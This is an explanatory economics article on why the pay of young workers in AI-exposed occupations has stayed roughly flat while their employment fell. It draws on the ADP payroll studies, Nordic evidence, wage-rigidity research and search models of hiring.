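# Why wages might not fall when demand for entry-level workers drops

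## What should happen to pay when employers want fewer entry-level workers?

Standard labour economics explains the pay of entry-level workers, meaning those in first or junior jobs, by how many of them employers want and how many people are willing to do the work. When employers want fewer, pay should fall, which should save some of the jobs because a few employers who would not hire at the old wage will hire at a lower one. American payroll records do not fit this prediction well. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that jobs for workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to artificial intelligence (AI) had fallen well behind those of their peers, while base pay, meaning contracted salary without bonuses or overtime, had barely diverged.

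Labour demand is the number of workers that employers would hire at each possible wage. A firm might want ten junior testers at $30 an hour and twelve at $25. Labour supply is the number of people who would take the job at each possible wage, and it normally rises with pay. The market wage is the one at which the two numbers are equal. If pay is higher than that, more people want the job than employers will hire, and applicants can undercut one another. If pay is lower, employers run short of workers and bid pay up. Economists say demand has fallen only when employers want fewer workers at every wage, as when software takes over part of the testers' work. A firm that hires fewer testers because testers have become expensive has the same demand as before.

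The textbook expectation that wages will fall concerns real and relative wages, so it can come true without any nominal pay cut. The nominal wage is pay in money terms, and the real wage is pay adjusted for inflation. A worker whose salary rises 2% in a year when prices rise 3% has taken a real cut of about 1%. The relative wage compares one group's pay with another's. If junior accountants' pay rises 6% while junior nurses' pay rises 9%, the accountants' relative wage has fallen by almost 3%.

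AI exposure is a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. Researchers usually build it from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. Fan (2025), in *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, asked GPT-4o whether a general AI model could perform each of 19,200 tasks in 862 occupations without human intervention. The answer was yes for about a third. An occupation's score is the share of its tasks that got a yes, which is 0.86 for economists and market researchers, 0.71 for electrical engineers and 0.08 for licensed practical nurses. The score measures what AI could do, and an employer in a highly exposed occupation may have bought no AI at all, so a high score doesn't show whether demand for workers has fallen. Usage records are closer to practice, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues also rank occupations by how often people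 bring their tasks to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The employment pattern for young workers looks much the same with both measures.

### How far pay falls

Two elasticities help quantify this argument. The elasticity of labour supply, *e*, is the percentage change in the number of people willing to do a job when its wage changes by 1%. The elasticity of labour demand is the percentage change in the number of workers employers want when the wage changes by 1%. It is negative because employers want fewer workers when pay is higher, and *n* is its size without the minus sign. A fall in demand of *d* percent means that employers would hire *d* percent fewer workers if the wage stayed the same.

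At the old wage there is then a gap of *d* percent between the people who want the work and the jobs on offer. Each 1% off the wage narrows the gap from both sides, because employers want *n* percent more workers and *e* percent of the workers lose interest. The gap closes once the wage has dropped far enough:

fall in pay = *d* / (*e* + *n*) percent

Employment ends up lower by the number of people who lost interest on the way down, which is *e* percent for each 1% off the wage:

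fall in jobs = *e* · *d* / (*e* + *n*) percent

This is the standard result, as in *Chapter 3 Quantification* of the open textbook *Introduction to Economic Analysis*, and it is an approximation for small changes. If both elasticities are constant, the new wage is exactly the old wage times (1 − *d*/100) to the power 1/(*e* + *n*).

Suppose demand falls 20% and *n* is 0.5. If young workers have few alternatives, so that *e* is also 0.5, pay falls 20% and jobs fall 10%. If they can easily do something else, and *e* is 3.5, pay falls only 5% and jobs fall 17.5%. (The exact formula gives 5.4% and 17.7%, so the approximation is close here.) If something stops the wage from moving at all, pay stays the same and jobs fall by the full 20%. Pay and jobs both fall in the first two cases. Davis relies on this logic in *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, a Federal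 Reserve Bank of Dallas article, in remarking that AI which simply automated jobs should lower both wages and employment.

The value of 0.5 for *n* is near the middle of published estimates. Lichter, Peichl and Siegloch (2014), in *The Own-Wage Elasticity of Labor Demand*, collected 1,334 estimates from 151 studies and found a mean size of 0.55 and a median of 0.42, with 83% of the estimates between zero and one. They also found signs that journals and authors favour larger estimates, which would make the true figure lower. But employers respond more to pay in the long run than in the short run, and more for low-skilled workers than for the average worker. Demand for one narrow group is probably even more elastic, because employers can substitute other workers. Fan uses 1.34 for substitution between occupations. If *n* is 1.34, the same 20% fall in demand lowers pay by 11% when *e* is 0.5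 and by 4% when *e* is 3.5.

The fall in jobs divided by the fall in pay equals *e*, whatever *n* and *d* are. So if only demand has changed, the observed changes in jobs and pay are enough to calculate the elasticity of supply.

A flat wage therefore does not by itself show that wages are rigid, meaning that they don't fall when demand does. A 5% relative fall in pay over the three and a half years since late 2022 is less than 1.5% a year, which ordinary differences in pay growth between occupations could easily hide. The figures would look nearly the same in an economy where pay adjusts freely and young people have good alternatives as in one where employers never change pay.

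### Where else young workers could go

The elasticity of labour supply depends on people's best alternative to a job, which economists call the outside option. For the labour market as a whole, the alternative is mostly not working, which few people can afford, so the total number of workers responds little to pay. For a single occupation, the alternative is another job that may be nearly as good, so even a small fall in pay relative to other occupations leads some people to leave. In Fan's model, nobody switches occupations if wages change by the same amount in all of them.

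The supply of 22-to-25-year-olds to junior accounting, for example, is elastic because they can choose a different occupation, even though they can't change their age. They can also choose more freely than older colleagues because they have little seniority or specialised experience to lose. Their choice is still limited, because many have already spent four years on a degree, and research generally finds that students' choice of field responds fairly weakly to expected earnings.

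*The Impact of Labour Demand Shocks When Occupational Labour Supplies Are Heterogeneous* (Böhm, Etheridge and Irastorza-Fadrique, 2025) uses German records to estimate how elastic labour supply is in 120 occupations, meaning how strongly it responds to wages, from how often men aged 25 to 59 moved between them. Between 1985 and 2010, a 1% rise in wages went with about 3.7% more employment in the half of occupations with the more elastic supply, and about 1.7% more in the other half. These are associations, and changes in supply will have caused some of the movement in wages and employment. Physicians and pharmacists, whose supply was the least elastic, had high wage growth and little growth in numbers, whereas assistants grew strongly in number with hardly any growth in wages. Supply was less elastic in occupations with more graduates, more analytical work and stricter certification rules.

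That last finding matters for AI because the exposed occupations are largely graduate ones. AI exposure is also clustered in occupations with similar skills. A mechanical engineer who loses out can become an electrical engineer, but that helps little if demand has dropped for both. Fan estimates a long-run supply elasticity of about 3 for the average occupation, and finds that the clustering of automation and AI exposure cuts workers' mobility by a third. Fan's estimates imply that pay falls by about 40% of the cut employers would need to keep everyone in their jobs. With the same average elasticity and no clustering, it would fall by about 30% of that cut.

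Fan's short-run estimate is far lower, at 0.07, based on movements between 15 broad groups of occupations. Taken literally, it means relative pay would have to fall by about 14% to shift 1% of the workers. The estimate mostly describes people with established careers, and new entrants should respond more. Even so, it means that elastic supply explains pay better over a decade than over three years.

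Brynjolfsson and colleagues report a 19% shortfall in young workers' jobs in the payroll data. If a fall in demand caused all of it, relative pay should be about 6% lower with a supply elasticity of 3, and 9 or 10% lower with an elasticity of 2, which is roughly what remains after the clustering. Keeping the pay gap under 1% would take an elasticity of 19 or more, far above both Fan's estimates and the German ones. Elastic supply probably explains part of the flatness in pay, but it is hard to see how it could explain all of it unless entrants are far more mobile than the workers in these studies.

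The single-occupation formula leaves out movement between occupations, which can spread a fall in pay to unexposed occupations too. Suppose half of all young people's jobs are in exposed occupations, and young people move between occupations so readily that pay stays equal across them. Demand falls 20% in the exposed half, *n* is 0.5, and the supply of young workers as a whole has an elasticity of 0.5. Overall demand for young workers has fallen 10%, and their pay falls 10% in exposed and unexposed occupations alike. Jobs fall 15% in the exposed half and rise 5% in the other. A comparison of exposed with unexposed occupations would show no difference in pay, although every young worker is earning 10% less.

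The American evidence is mixed on whether displaced young workers moved into less exposed occupations and lowered young people's pay generally. The two most exposed fifths of occupations held some 57% of jobs for 22-to-25-year-olds in late 2022, which is about the right share for this explanation, and young workers' jobs in the less exposed occupations grew by about 10%. But older workers' jobs in those occupations grew too, with no clear ordering by age, which is not what one would expect if many displaced young people had moved into them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found little difference in pay trends between age groups, although a general fall in young people's pay should have produced one.

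### Looking for the queue

Supply can also fall at the same time as demand. Students who read that junior programming jobs are disappearing may enrol in something else, and a few years later fewer people want those jobs at any given wage. A fall in supply of *s* percent raises pay by *s*/(*e* + *n*) percent and lowers employment by a further *n* · *s*/(*e* + *n*) percent. Combined with the fall in demand, it changes pay by (*s* − *d*)/(*e* + *n*) percent. If the two falls are equal, pay does not change and jobs fall by *d* percent, whatever the elasticities. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that a drop in supply may be one reason the pay of young software developers grew somewhat faster than that of older ones for a while after ChatGPT appeared. They also mention the possibility that firms cut back mainly on hiring lower-paid engineers.

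A rigid wage and equal falls in supply and demand produce identical pay and employment figures, so those figures alone can't be used to tell them apart. The difference is that a rigid wage leaves some people waiting for jobs. The table shows an occupation that starts with 100 entry-level workers and loses 20% of its demand, with *n* at 0.5.

| | Change in pay | Workers in the occupation afterwards | People who want the job at the new going wage and cannot get it |
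|---|---|---|---|
| Supply inelastic (*e* = 0.5) | −20% | 90 | 0 |
| Supply elastic (*e* = 3.5) | −5% | 82.5 | 0 |
| Wage cannot move | 0% | 80 | 20 |
| Supply falls 20% as well | 0% | 80 | 0 |

With elastic supply, 17.5 people have left the occupation. They would have stayed at the old wage, but at the new wage they prefer what they are doing now, so they do not count as a queue. When the wage cannot change, 20 people who don't have the job would take it on the same terms as those who do.

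An early draft of *Labor Rationing*, a study of casual labour in India, defines a worker as rationed out of a job if he would prefer it, at the existing wage, to what he is currently doing, and if he is employable at that wage. The second condition matters when considering AI's effects. An applicant whom no employer would find worth the going salary, even with a vacancy open, is not rationed in this sense.

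*Labor Rationing* (Breza, Kaur and Shamdasani, 2021) reports an unusually direct test of whether everyone who wants work at the going wage already has it. The researchers hired 24% of the local labour force for month-long jobs outside the local labour markets. If everyone who wanted work already had it, local employers would have to compete for fewer workers, and pay should rise. In the peak months of the year, wages rose at once and local employment fell. In the lean months, wages did not change, and neither did total employment, because other workers replaced those who had left. Breza and colleagues conclude that over a quarter of the labour supply was rationed in those months.

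Hiring away a quarter of America's junior analysts to test for a queue of workers isn't practical, so economists look for indirect signs, such as the number of applicants. Holzer, Katz and Krueger (1991), in *Job Queues and Wages*, reasoned that if a legal minimum holds pay above the market level, jobs that pay exactly the minimum should attract many applicants. They found that these openings drew more applications than openings paying slightly more or slightly less.

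When jobs differ, the number of applicants for each is weak evidence of whether a particular wage is too high. Faberman and Menzio (2016), in *Evidence on the Relationship between Recruiting and Starting Wage*, found that vacancies with higher starting pay received fewer applications per week and took longer to fill. They attribute this to people applying for jobs that suit them and to wide variation among jobs and workers. Tracking similar entry-level openings over time would be more informative, but AI has made that harder too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that AI leads employers to post more jobs they have less intention of filling.

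Unemployment figures, by contrast, may leave out some of the people waiting for jobs. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research article *Unemployment in Informal Labor Markets in Developing Countries*, people who cannot find wage work may turn to self-employment or gig jobs, and the usual survey questions can then drastically underestimate how many people want wage work but can't find it. For example, a graduate who delivers food while applying for analyst jobs counts as employed.

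American data give at least a hint that young people are queuing for jobs. Davis cites a Dallas Fed colleague, Tyler Atkinson, who argues that employment among under-25s fell because young people entering the labour force were slow to find jobs, not because firms laid them off. That would not happen if they had happily chosen other occupations. But the low job-finding rate covers jobs of every kind, and hiring has slowed since 2022 for all age groups. The rate does not show that people are waiting for exposed jobs in particular, or that employers would find them worth the going wage.

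Pay may not fall as the benchmark predicts, because employers may be reluctant to cut it or may decide that a beginner isn't worth hiring even at lower pay. AI may also take over the simple part of a job and leave work for which employers will pay more. Or pay may fall as predicted without the fall showing in the data. Average pay can stay up because the lowest-paid workers are no longer counted in it. Grigsby (2025), in *Does Skill Heterogeneity Affect Aggregate Employment-Wage Comovements?*, finds that when workers with different skills change tasks or enter employment, this looks like a change in supply in a model that treats all workers as alike. Struggling firms and the wages they pay can drop out of the data, and employers can cut bonuses while leaving salaries unchanged.

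## What has happened to jobs and pay for young workers in occupations exposed to AI?

The most detailed figures on young workers' jobs and pay come from ADP, which runs payroll for American firms that employ over 26 million people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use records from the firms that appear in the data every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which gives them 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers in any month. Household surveys are too small to provide figures this detailed. The government's monthly Current Population Survey reaches 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25, and its estimates for single occupations often swing by 20% or more between months.

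ADP matches each job title to an occupation. About 30% of workers have no title on record, and the researchers fill in many of these using the same worker's records from other months. They rank occupations by an exposure score that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. A task counts fully towards the score if a large language model could at least halve the time it takes, and counts half if the model would need extra software to do so. The most exposed fifth of occupations includes customer service representatives, accountants and software developers, while the least exposed fifth includes cleaners, construction labourers and dishwashers.

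### The gap in jobs

Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. This left employment in the exposed occupations 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (89 rather than 110 for every 100 young workers at the start). The same calculation gave a 15% shortfall with data to July 2025. About half of the 19% shortfall is growth that did not happen, and total employment of this age group in the panel fell by only 2%.

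Employment of 35-to-49-year-olds in the same exposed occupations grew by about 10%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The difference is 5 points for 26-to-30-year-olds, which is within the margin of error, and close to zero for older groups.

The decline is steeper in occupations where people use AI to take over work. Anthropic's usage records distinguish conversations in which someone hands Claude a whole task from those in which they work on it together. Among the youngest workers, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in handing over tasks, and this link weakens steadily with age. Working on tasks together with Claude has no clear link with young people's jobs. In the states that use Claude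 most for their size, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 19%, and the fall was smallest in the states that use it least. Both patterns are consistent with AI being a cause, but the occupations and states that use AI heavily differ from the others in many ways.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the gap came from differences in hiring. They count a hire when a worker appears at a firm where they did not work the month before, and a separation when a worker disappears from one. Since 2022, both rates have fallen at every age. Young people's separation rate fell at least as much in the most exposed fifth of occupations as in the least exposed, whereas a wave of layoffs would have raised it. Their hiring rate fell further in the most exposed fifth.

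The share of the employment gap explained by reduced hiring depends partly on how hires and separations are counted. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, use the Census Bureau's Quarterly Workforce Indicators and rank industries by exposure because the data don't include occupations. In 21 states with long records, employment of 22-to-24-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of industries had fallen about 16% by the end of 2025, relative both to other industries and to workers aged 35 to 44. Separations account for about 80% of the net loss when every hire and separation is counted, but hiring accounts for about 60% when people who joined and left within the same quarter are left out. The net loss is the same either way, because each of these short jobs adds one hire and one separation. The evidence for reduced hiring as the explanation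 is therefore strongest for jobs that last longer.

Employers set starting pay each time they fill a job, so if they have adjusted mainly by hiring fewer beginners, any fall in pay would probably appear first among the beginners they still hire.

### The pay figures

Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that average annual base pay, adjusted for inflation, has moved in much the same way across age groups and levels of AI exposure. But the average can mislead, because a firm that stops hiring beginners keeps its longer-serving, better-paid staff. So they also look at job-stayers (people who remained with the same employer) and new hires.

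Among workers who stayed in their jobs, real base pay grew slightly more slowly in the more exposed jobs. This is the only sign in the payroll data of the textbook effect on pay, but it doesn't match the employment pattern, because pay growth was slower for stayers of all ages while only young people's employment fell behind. Among new hires, starting pay had no obvious relation to exposure for young workers and rose a little faster in exposed jobs for older ones.

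The paper presents these results as charts, with no estimate of the pay gap and no margin of error, so it is hard to know how large a fall could go undetected. The previous section's benchmark was a relative fall of about 6%, if lower demand explains the whole shortfall in jobs and the elasticity of supply is 3. In the chart for job-stayers, every group's average pay stays roughly between 2% below and 4% above its November 2022 level, so a 6% gap would span that whole range. The chart for new hires covers a range more than three times as wide, so a 3% fall in young people's starting pay in exposed jobs could easily go unnoticed.

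Young software developers are an exception, because for a while their pay grew faster than that of older developers, the opposite of what the textbook predicts when demand drops. The difference had shrunk by the end of the data, though, and young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations as a whole show no such rise. Whether the cause was fewer applicants or fewer lower-paid engineers among the hires, the rise seems specific to software development rather than typical of exposed work.

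Brynjolfsson and colleagues give two possible explanations for the flat pay. One is that AI's opposing effects on pay may be cancelling out. This is based on work by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson, who argue that technology can raise an occupation's pay by taking over its simple tasks, or lower it by taking over its expert ones. The other explanation is that wages are slow to adjust in the short run. Only the second explanation necessarily means that more people want these jobs at current pay than can get them. Payroll records can't show whether that is happening, because they cover only people who have jobs.

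### What else could have reduced hiring

Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their findings as facts about employment and make no claim about how much AI caused. In their summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) add that they don't regard any single study, including this one, as definitive. Several other things happened to young office workers around the same time.

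The first complication is that exposed and unexposed occupations were already on different paths before ChatGPT. In a second panel, of firms with records back to 2018, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2018–19 and mid-2020, as the pandemic hit manual and service work harder. By November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, relative employment had fallen back to near its old level. It then fell by about another 17 points, which the unwinding of a pandemic boom would not explain by itself. But the decline began in 2020, and whatever started it may have continued after 2022.

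The table shows how the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for three rival explanations. The figures are in percentage points and cover 22-to-25-year-olds from November 2022 to June 2026, with 95% margins of error in brackets.

| Adjustment for | Firms observed since 2018 | Firms observed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 (±7) | −19.3 (±6) |
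| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 (±8) | −17.4 (±7) |
| Remote work | −15.2 (±9) | −18.5 (±9) |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 (±10) | −5.9 (±15) |
| All three | −8.0 (±11) | −5.1 (±15) |

**Interest rates.** Adjusting for how sensitive occupations are to interest rates barely changes the gap. American rates began to rise in March 2022, and higher rates make firms hire less, but exposed occupations are on average less sensitive to them, since the most sensitive work is in fields such as construction. The gap has also kept growing since rates peaked. However, the authors acknowledge that their measure of sensitivity comes from how employment responded to rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss the effect of the 2022 increases on software companies and other office employers. Meng and Chen's own test was too weak to rule interest rates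 out. The gap is still 19 points without computer occupations and 17 without technology firms, which suggests that it isn't just the result of technology firms correcting for overhiring.

Using job advertisements and online professional profiles, Lambert and Schindler find that much of the link between AI exposure and junior hiring disappears once they account for remote work. This would make sense if beginners are harder to train and supervise remotely. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same analysis on the ADP data, but found that the link with AI exposure remains and the link with remote work disappears. When they include both factors, each standard deviation of AI exposure is associated with a 1.5-percentage-point drop in the junior share of new hires from 2019 to 2025.

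Starting from 2019 makes that fall look larger. The same estimate was 0.6 points below its 2019 level in both 2018 and 2022, before ChatGPT could have had much effect. Measured from 2018, the fall by 2025 is closer to 0.9 points. The two research teams also define "junior" differently, one by the seniority of the role and the other by age. The effects of AI and remote work are also hard to separate, because the jobs that people can do from home are largely the ones that AI can help with. Only two occupations suited to remote work are in the fifth of occupations least exposed to AI.

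Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation has by far the largest effect, and halves the estimate. Whether the smaller figure is better depends on why education matters. AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that people learn from textbooks. In that case, having many graduates is part of what makes an occupation vulnerable, and the adjustment removes some of AI's real effect. But something else may have hurt young graduates, such as schooling disrupted by the pandemic, and then the smaller figure is better. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two figures as the ends of a range. Their other evidence on this is mixed. Among occupations where most workers are graduates, the more exposed ones have done about as badly as the less exposed ones. Among occupations with few graduates, the more exposed ones have clearly done worse, which a general slump in graduate work would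 not explain.

Rodgers and Kassens, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, describe a "low-hire, low-fire" economy, which hurts anyone who does not yet have a job. Exposed occupations recruit more people straight from college, so a general hiring freeze would hit their youngest workers hardest even if AI had no effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap between exposed and less exposed occupations also appears in jobs that need no degree and among 18-to-21-year-olds, where the two kinds of occupation differ less in when they recruit.

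Meng and Chen's results give more support to the idea of a freeze. If young people's hiring rates had moved in proportion to those of older workers in the same industries, the loss of young jobs through hiring would have been larger than it was. They also find that the relative employment of young workers in these industries fell by about 15% around the 2001 recession and 18% around that of 2008–09, compared with 16% now. Generative AI had nothing to do with the first two declines. Outside recessions, relative employment rarely moved by more than 8 or 9% in either direction. But in the earlier downturns the exposed industries also cut older workers, whereas now they employ slightly more of them than before.

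The payroll panel may also exaggerate the employment gap between the most and least exposed young workers. From 2022 to 2024 it shows a gap of 13 percentage points. The American Community Survey, a large annual government survey, shows only 2 points for the same years, or about 5 without the Census Bureau's recently revised weights. The two sources agree closely in professional services, information and finance, at 21 and 23 points, and disagree most in education, health and public administration. ADP's clients also tend to be larger firms, and a young person who takes a job at a firm outside the panel appears in the data as a lost job. The gap is also smaller when Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations at the same employer. Young people's employment is then about 7% lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations and 11% lower in the next fifth, and the 7% figure is no longer statistically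 significant under the stricter sample rules of their 2025 version.

### When flat pay is a puzzle

More expensive credit, remote work, a hiring freeze and AI would all reduce the number of entry-level workers employers want at a given wage. In the standard account, each should push young people's relative pay down. So even if AI played no part, economists would still have to explain why pay had not moved.

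Roughly level pay needs explaining only if demand for young workers fell. If fewer young people are applying for these jobs, or if the jobs have moved to firms outside the ADP panel, we would expect pay to stay roughly level. But if worse schooling means graduates now arrive with weaker skills, employers want fewer of them at the old wage. That is a fall in demand, so their pay should drop too.

If the true shortfall in jobs is only half of 19%, as the estimate that adjusts for education suggests, the expected fall in relative pay is about 3% instead of 6%, or less than 1% a year. The gap in the American Community Survey implies a total fall of less than 2%, which is too small to expect to see in a chart. The puzzle is serious only if the payroll figure is close to right for the whole economy, or if young people have much less choice of occupation in the short run than an elasticity of 3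 implies. The second is quite plausible, since Fan's short-run estimate for workers in general is far below 3.

### New hires' earnings in government records

Meng and Chen's paper comes closest to an independent check on starting pay. It uses the Census data on average monthly earnings of new hires who stay for at least a full quarter, and compares early 2023 through the third quarter of 2025 with the four quarters before ChatGPT's release. For 22-to-24-year-olds, these earnings rose by about 1% in the most exposed industries and 5% in the others. The difference is 3.7 points, with a margin of error of 3.3. Older hires' earnings also rose 1 point less in exposed industries. The gap was therefore about 2.7 points larger for young hires than for older ones, a difference that is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

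Meng and Chen call the estimated 2.7-point fall in pay imprecise and draw little from it, but it is not evidence that pay held up. The margin of error runs from a small rise to a 6% fall, so it includes both zero and the textbook prediction. The central estimate fits the textbook rather well. Over nearly the same period, young workers' relative employment in the exposed industries averaged about 7% below its earlier level. Together, these figures imply a supply elasticity a little under 3, close to Fan's long-run figure, though with estimates this rough the match could be luck.

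These earnings also differ from a salary in ways that could create or hide a gap. Monthly earnings depend on hours, so beginners who get fewer shifts appear to have taken a pay cut. The figures exclude anyone who left within a few months, and they cover everyone in an industry, such as a bank's security guards as well as its analysts. The ADP records avoid these problems and show no clear fall in starting pay, but a 3% difference could easily be too small to see in the charts, so the two sources do not really conflict. Other studies find lower wages in exposed work, mostly with different data and methods.

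### Denmark, Norway and collective bargaining

Danish data, unlike ADP's, allow a comparison between people who use AI and people who don't. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers and customer support staff, in late 2024 and linked their answers to official monthly records of earnings and hours. Since ChatGPT appeared, chatbot users' earnings have changed by about as much as those of comparable non-users, and the estimates rule out an average effect of more than 2% after two years. The same is true of daily users and of people who report large gains in productivity. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for users who changed occupation than for other employed workers, but too few users changed occupation to affect the average.

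Young people's employment in exposed occupations has declined in Denmark too. But Humlum and Vestergaard find that it fell no more at workplaces that encourage chatbot use than at those that don't. This is some of the best evidence against AI as the main cause, although it isn't conclusive. Firms that have not adopted AI may also hire fewer juniors, because they expect to adopt it soon or are losing business to firms that have. The Danish records end in December 2024, and in America the gap has grown since then.

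The Danish study is good evidence that using AI has not changed a worker's own pay, but it provides little evidence on whether weaker demand has lowered pay for everyone in an occupation. It compares workers who use chatbots with workers who do not. If Danish firms in general wanted fewer junior accountants and the going rate fell by 5%, both groups would earn 5% less, and the comparison would show no effect.

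Norway shows little sign of the American pattern, even in jobs. *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* (Hernæs and Kostøl, 2026) uses records of all private-sector employment up to February 2026. Since October 2022, employment has grown by 0.1% in the most exposed occupations and 0.3% in the least exposed. The paper finds some decline among young software developers, but across all occupations the relative decline for the most exposed young workers is close to zero, with a wide margin of error. Its youngest group covers ages 21 to 30, which could make a fall among 22-to-25-year-olds look smaller, since the American gap is much smaller after 25.

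Hernæs and Kostøl also summarise other Nordic work. In Sweden, Lodefalk and colleagues found that employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed quarter of occupations had fallen 5.5% by early 2025, after allowing for differences between employers. They attributed part of the fall to higher interest rates. Kauhanen and Rouvinen's Finnish study is in line with their earlier findings of no effect. A second Norwegian study, by Vatne and colleagues, does look at wages and found no relation between them and AI exposure, as measured from Claude use. Unemployment, however, rose more between 2022 and 2025 in the more exposed occupations.

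Collective bargaining is a reason to be careful about applying Nordic pay results to the United States. In Norway, unions and employers' organisations negotiate agreements for whole sectors, which keep wages closer together than in the United States. An employer who wants fewer juniors may be unable to offer them lower pay, and then the whole adjustment comes through fewer jobs. Flat wages in Norway would therefore be unsurprising even if demand for juniors had dropped a lot.

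Yet bargaining probably explains less of the Nordic evidence than this suggests. Most workers in the 11 Danish occupations negotiate pay with their own employer every year. Humlum and Vestergaard find no effect on earnings in any of these occupations, including those with flexible pay, and an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Small Labor Market Effects*, reports the same for early-career jobs. If agreements had held pay up against a fall in demand as large as the American one, the loss of young people's jobs should be at least as large as in the United States, but the Norwegian and Swedish losses are much smaller. More likely, demand for young workers has fallen less in those countries or has yet to fall.

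Union bargaining can explain very little of why pay might not fall in the United States. Meng and Chen divide the private sector into groups by state and industry, and in the median group only about 5% of workers belong to a union. The gap in young people's employment is somewhat larger in the more unionised half of these groups, at about 20% against 15%, as one would expect if unions protect pay at the cost of entry-level jobs. But states with "right-to-work" laws, which weaken unions by letting workers in unionised workplaces opt out of paying fees, have the same gap as other states. Meng and Chen added both comparisons after seeing their main results. Most young Americans in exposed occupations have no union contract that stops employers from offering less, so if their pay is rigid, the reason must lie mainly in employers' own choices.

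## How often do employers cut pay, for current staff and for new hires?

Few young Americans have union contracts, so whether their pay can fall depends mostly on what employers normally do with pay when they need fewer people. Economists call the tendency of wages not to fall downward wage rigidity, and it can be nominal or real. Under nominal rigidity, an employer won't cut pay in dollars, so someone on $50,000 keeps getting at least $50,000. Under real rigidity, an employer won't let pay lose purchasing power, so if prices rise 3%, the same person gets at least $51,500. An employer who avoids only nominal cuts can still make labour cheaper by withholding raises while prices rise.

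If pay cuts are much rarer than raises, that only suggests that something keeps employers from cutting pay, since they may not have wanted to. Pay that doesn't fall when demand is clearly falling is better evidence.

### People who keep their jobs

Household surveys are a poor way to count pay cuts. Researchers usually divide reported earnings by reported hours, so someone who rounds their hours differently from one year to the next appears to have had a raise or a cut. Payroll records contain the contracted rate. *Aggregate Nominal Wage Adjustments* (Grigsby, Hurst and Yildirmaz, 2021) uses payroll records from ADP, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues do. It finds that only about 2% of workers who stayed in their jobs had a cut in nominal base pay in a given year, and about 35% had no change.

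The working-paper version, Grigsby, Hurst and Yildirmaz (2019), covers 2008 to 2016 and workers aged 21 to 60 at firms with more than 50 employees. Base pay cuts were more common for salaried workers (3.6% a year) than for hourly ones (1.8%), and the average cut was about 7%. About 9% of job-stayers had a raise of up to 2%, while 27% had one of between 2% and 4%, which suggests that employers give either a noticeable raise or none. A typical job-stayer's base wage stayed the same for about six quarters.

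Pay is much less rigid when the measure includes more than base pay. When Grigsby and colleagues added bonuses, 16% of workers who stayed in their jobs earned less than the year before. *How Prevalent Is Downward Rigidity in Nominal Wages* (Jardim, Solon and Vigdor, 2019) also re-examines the assumption that employers cannot cut nominal wages, using payroll records from Washington State. The AI payroll study reports base pay, the part of pay that employers cut least.

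Pay cuts become more common in a recession. During the Great Recession of 2008–09, 6.6% of salaried workers in the ADP records took a nominal cut in base pay, and shrinking firms were more likely to cut pay than stable or growing ones. In *The U.S. Labor Market during the Beginning of the Pandemic Recession*, Cajner, Crane and colleagues found that businesses cut nominal wages for almost 7 million workers in the 2020 recession and skipped regular raises for many others. Grigsby, Hurst and colleagues (2021), in *Nominal Wage Adjustments during the Pandemic Recession*, counted as many cuts within three months as in the whole of the Great Recession.

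American employers can cut pay quickly when they want to, but the pay cuts of 2020 did little for low-paid workers. Employers mostly cut the pay of high earners and soon reversed many of the cuts, especially for that group, while job losses fell mainly on the low-paid. Firms that cut pay also shed the most jobs, and the researchers conclude that, at least in so large a shock, pay cuts did not replace job cuts. Firms that now hire fewer beginners are in a different position, because many are still adding experienced staff. No evidence from the last two recessions suggests that firms in that position would cut anyone's base pay.

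### Why the pay of new hires matters most

An employer who is deciding whether to hire one more person has to weigh what that person will cost. The pay of people already on the staff doesn't enter into it. Pissarides (2009), in *The Unemployment Volatility Puzzle*, made this point with a model of hiring in which filling a job takes time and money. In its simplest form, firms go on advertising jobs until

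(*p* − *w*) / (*r* + *s*) = *c* / *q*

where *p* is what a worker produces in a period, *w* is the wage, *r* is the interest rate, *s* is the chance that the job ends in that period, *c* is the cost of keeping a vacancy open and *q* is the chance of filling it. The left side is the profit a firm can expect from a filled job over its whole life. The right side is what the firm can expect to spend on filling it.

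Small rigidities in new hires' pay can have large effects on hiring because the profit on a worker is small compared with the wage. In the 2007 lecture on which the article is based, Pissarides uses values that put the wage at about 98% of what the worker produces. Suppose a beginner produces $100 and is paid $98. If output and the wage both fall by 1%, the profit falls from $2 to $1.98 and hiring barely changes. If output falls by 1% but the wage stays at $98, the profit halves. With the lecture's values, the number of vacancies per unemployed person would then have to fall by three quarters before employers could again recover the cost of advertising a job. The effect is smaller when the profit is larger. If the wage is $80 and doesn't change, the same fall in output reduces the profit by only 5%.

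Strictly, *w* is the pay a firm expects to give a worker over the life of the job, regardless of when it pays. An employer who keeps starting pay the same but plans smaller raises has already made entry-level hires cheaper. Starting pay is therefore a good but incomplete guide to the cost of a new hire.

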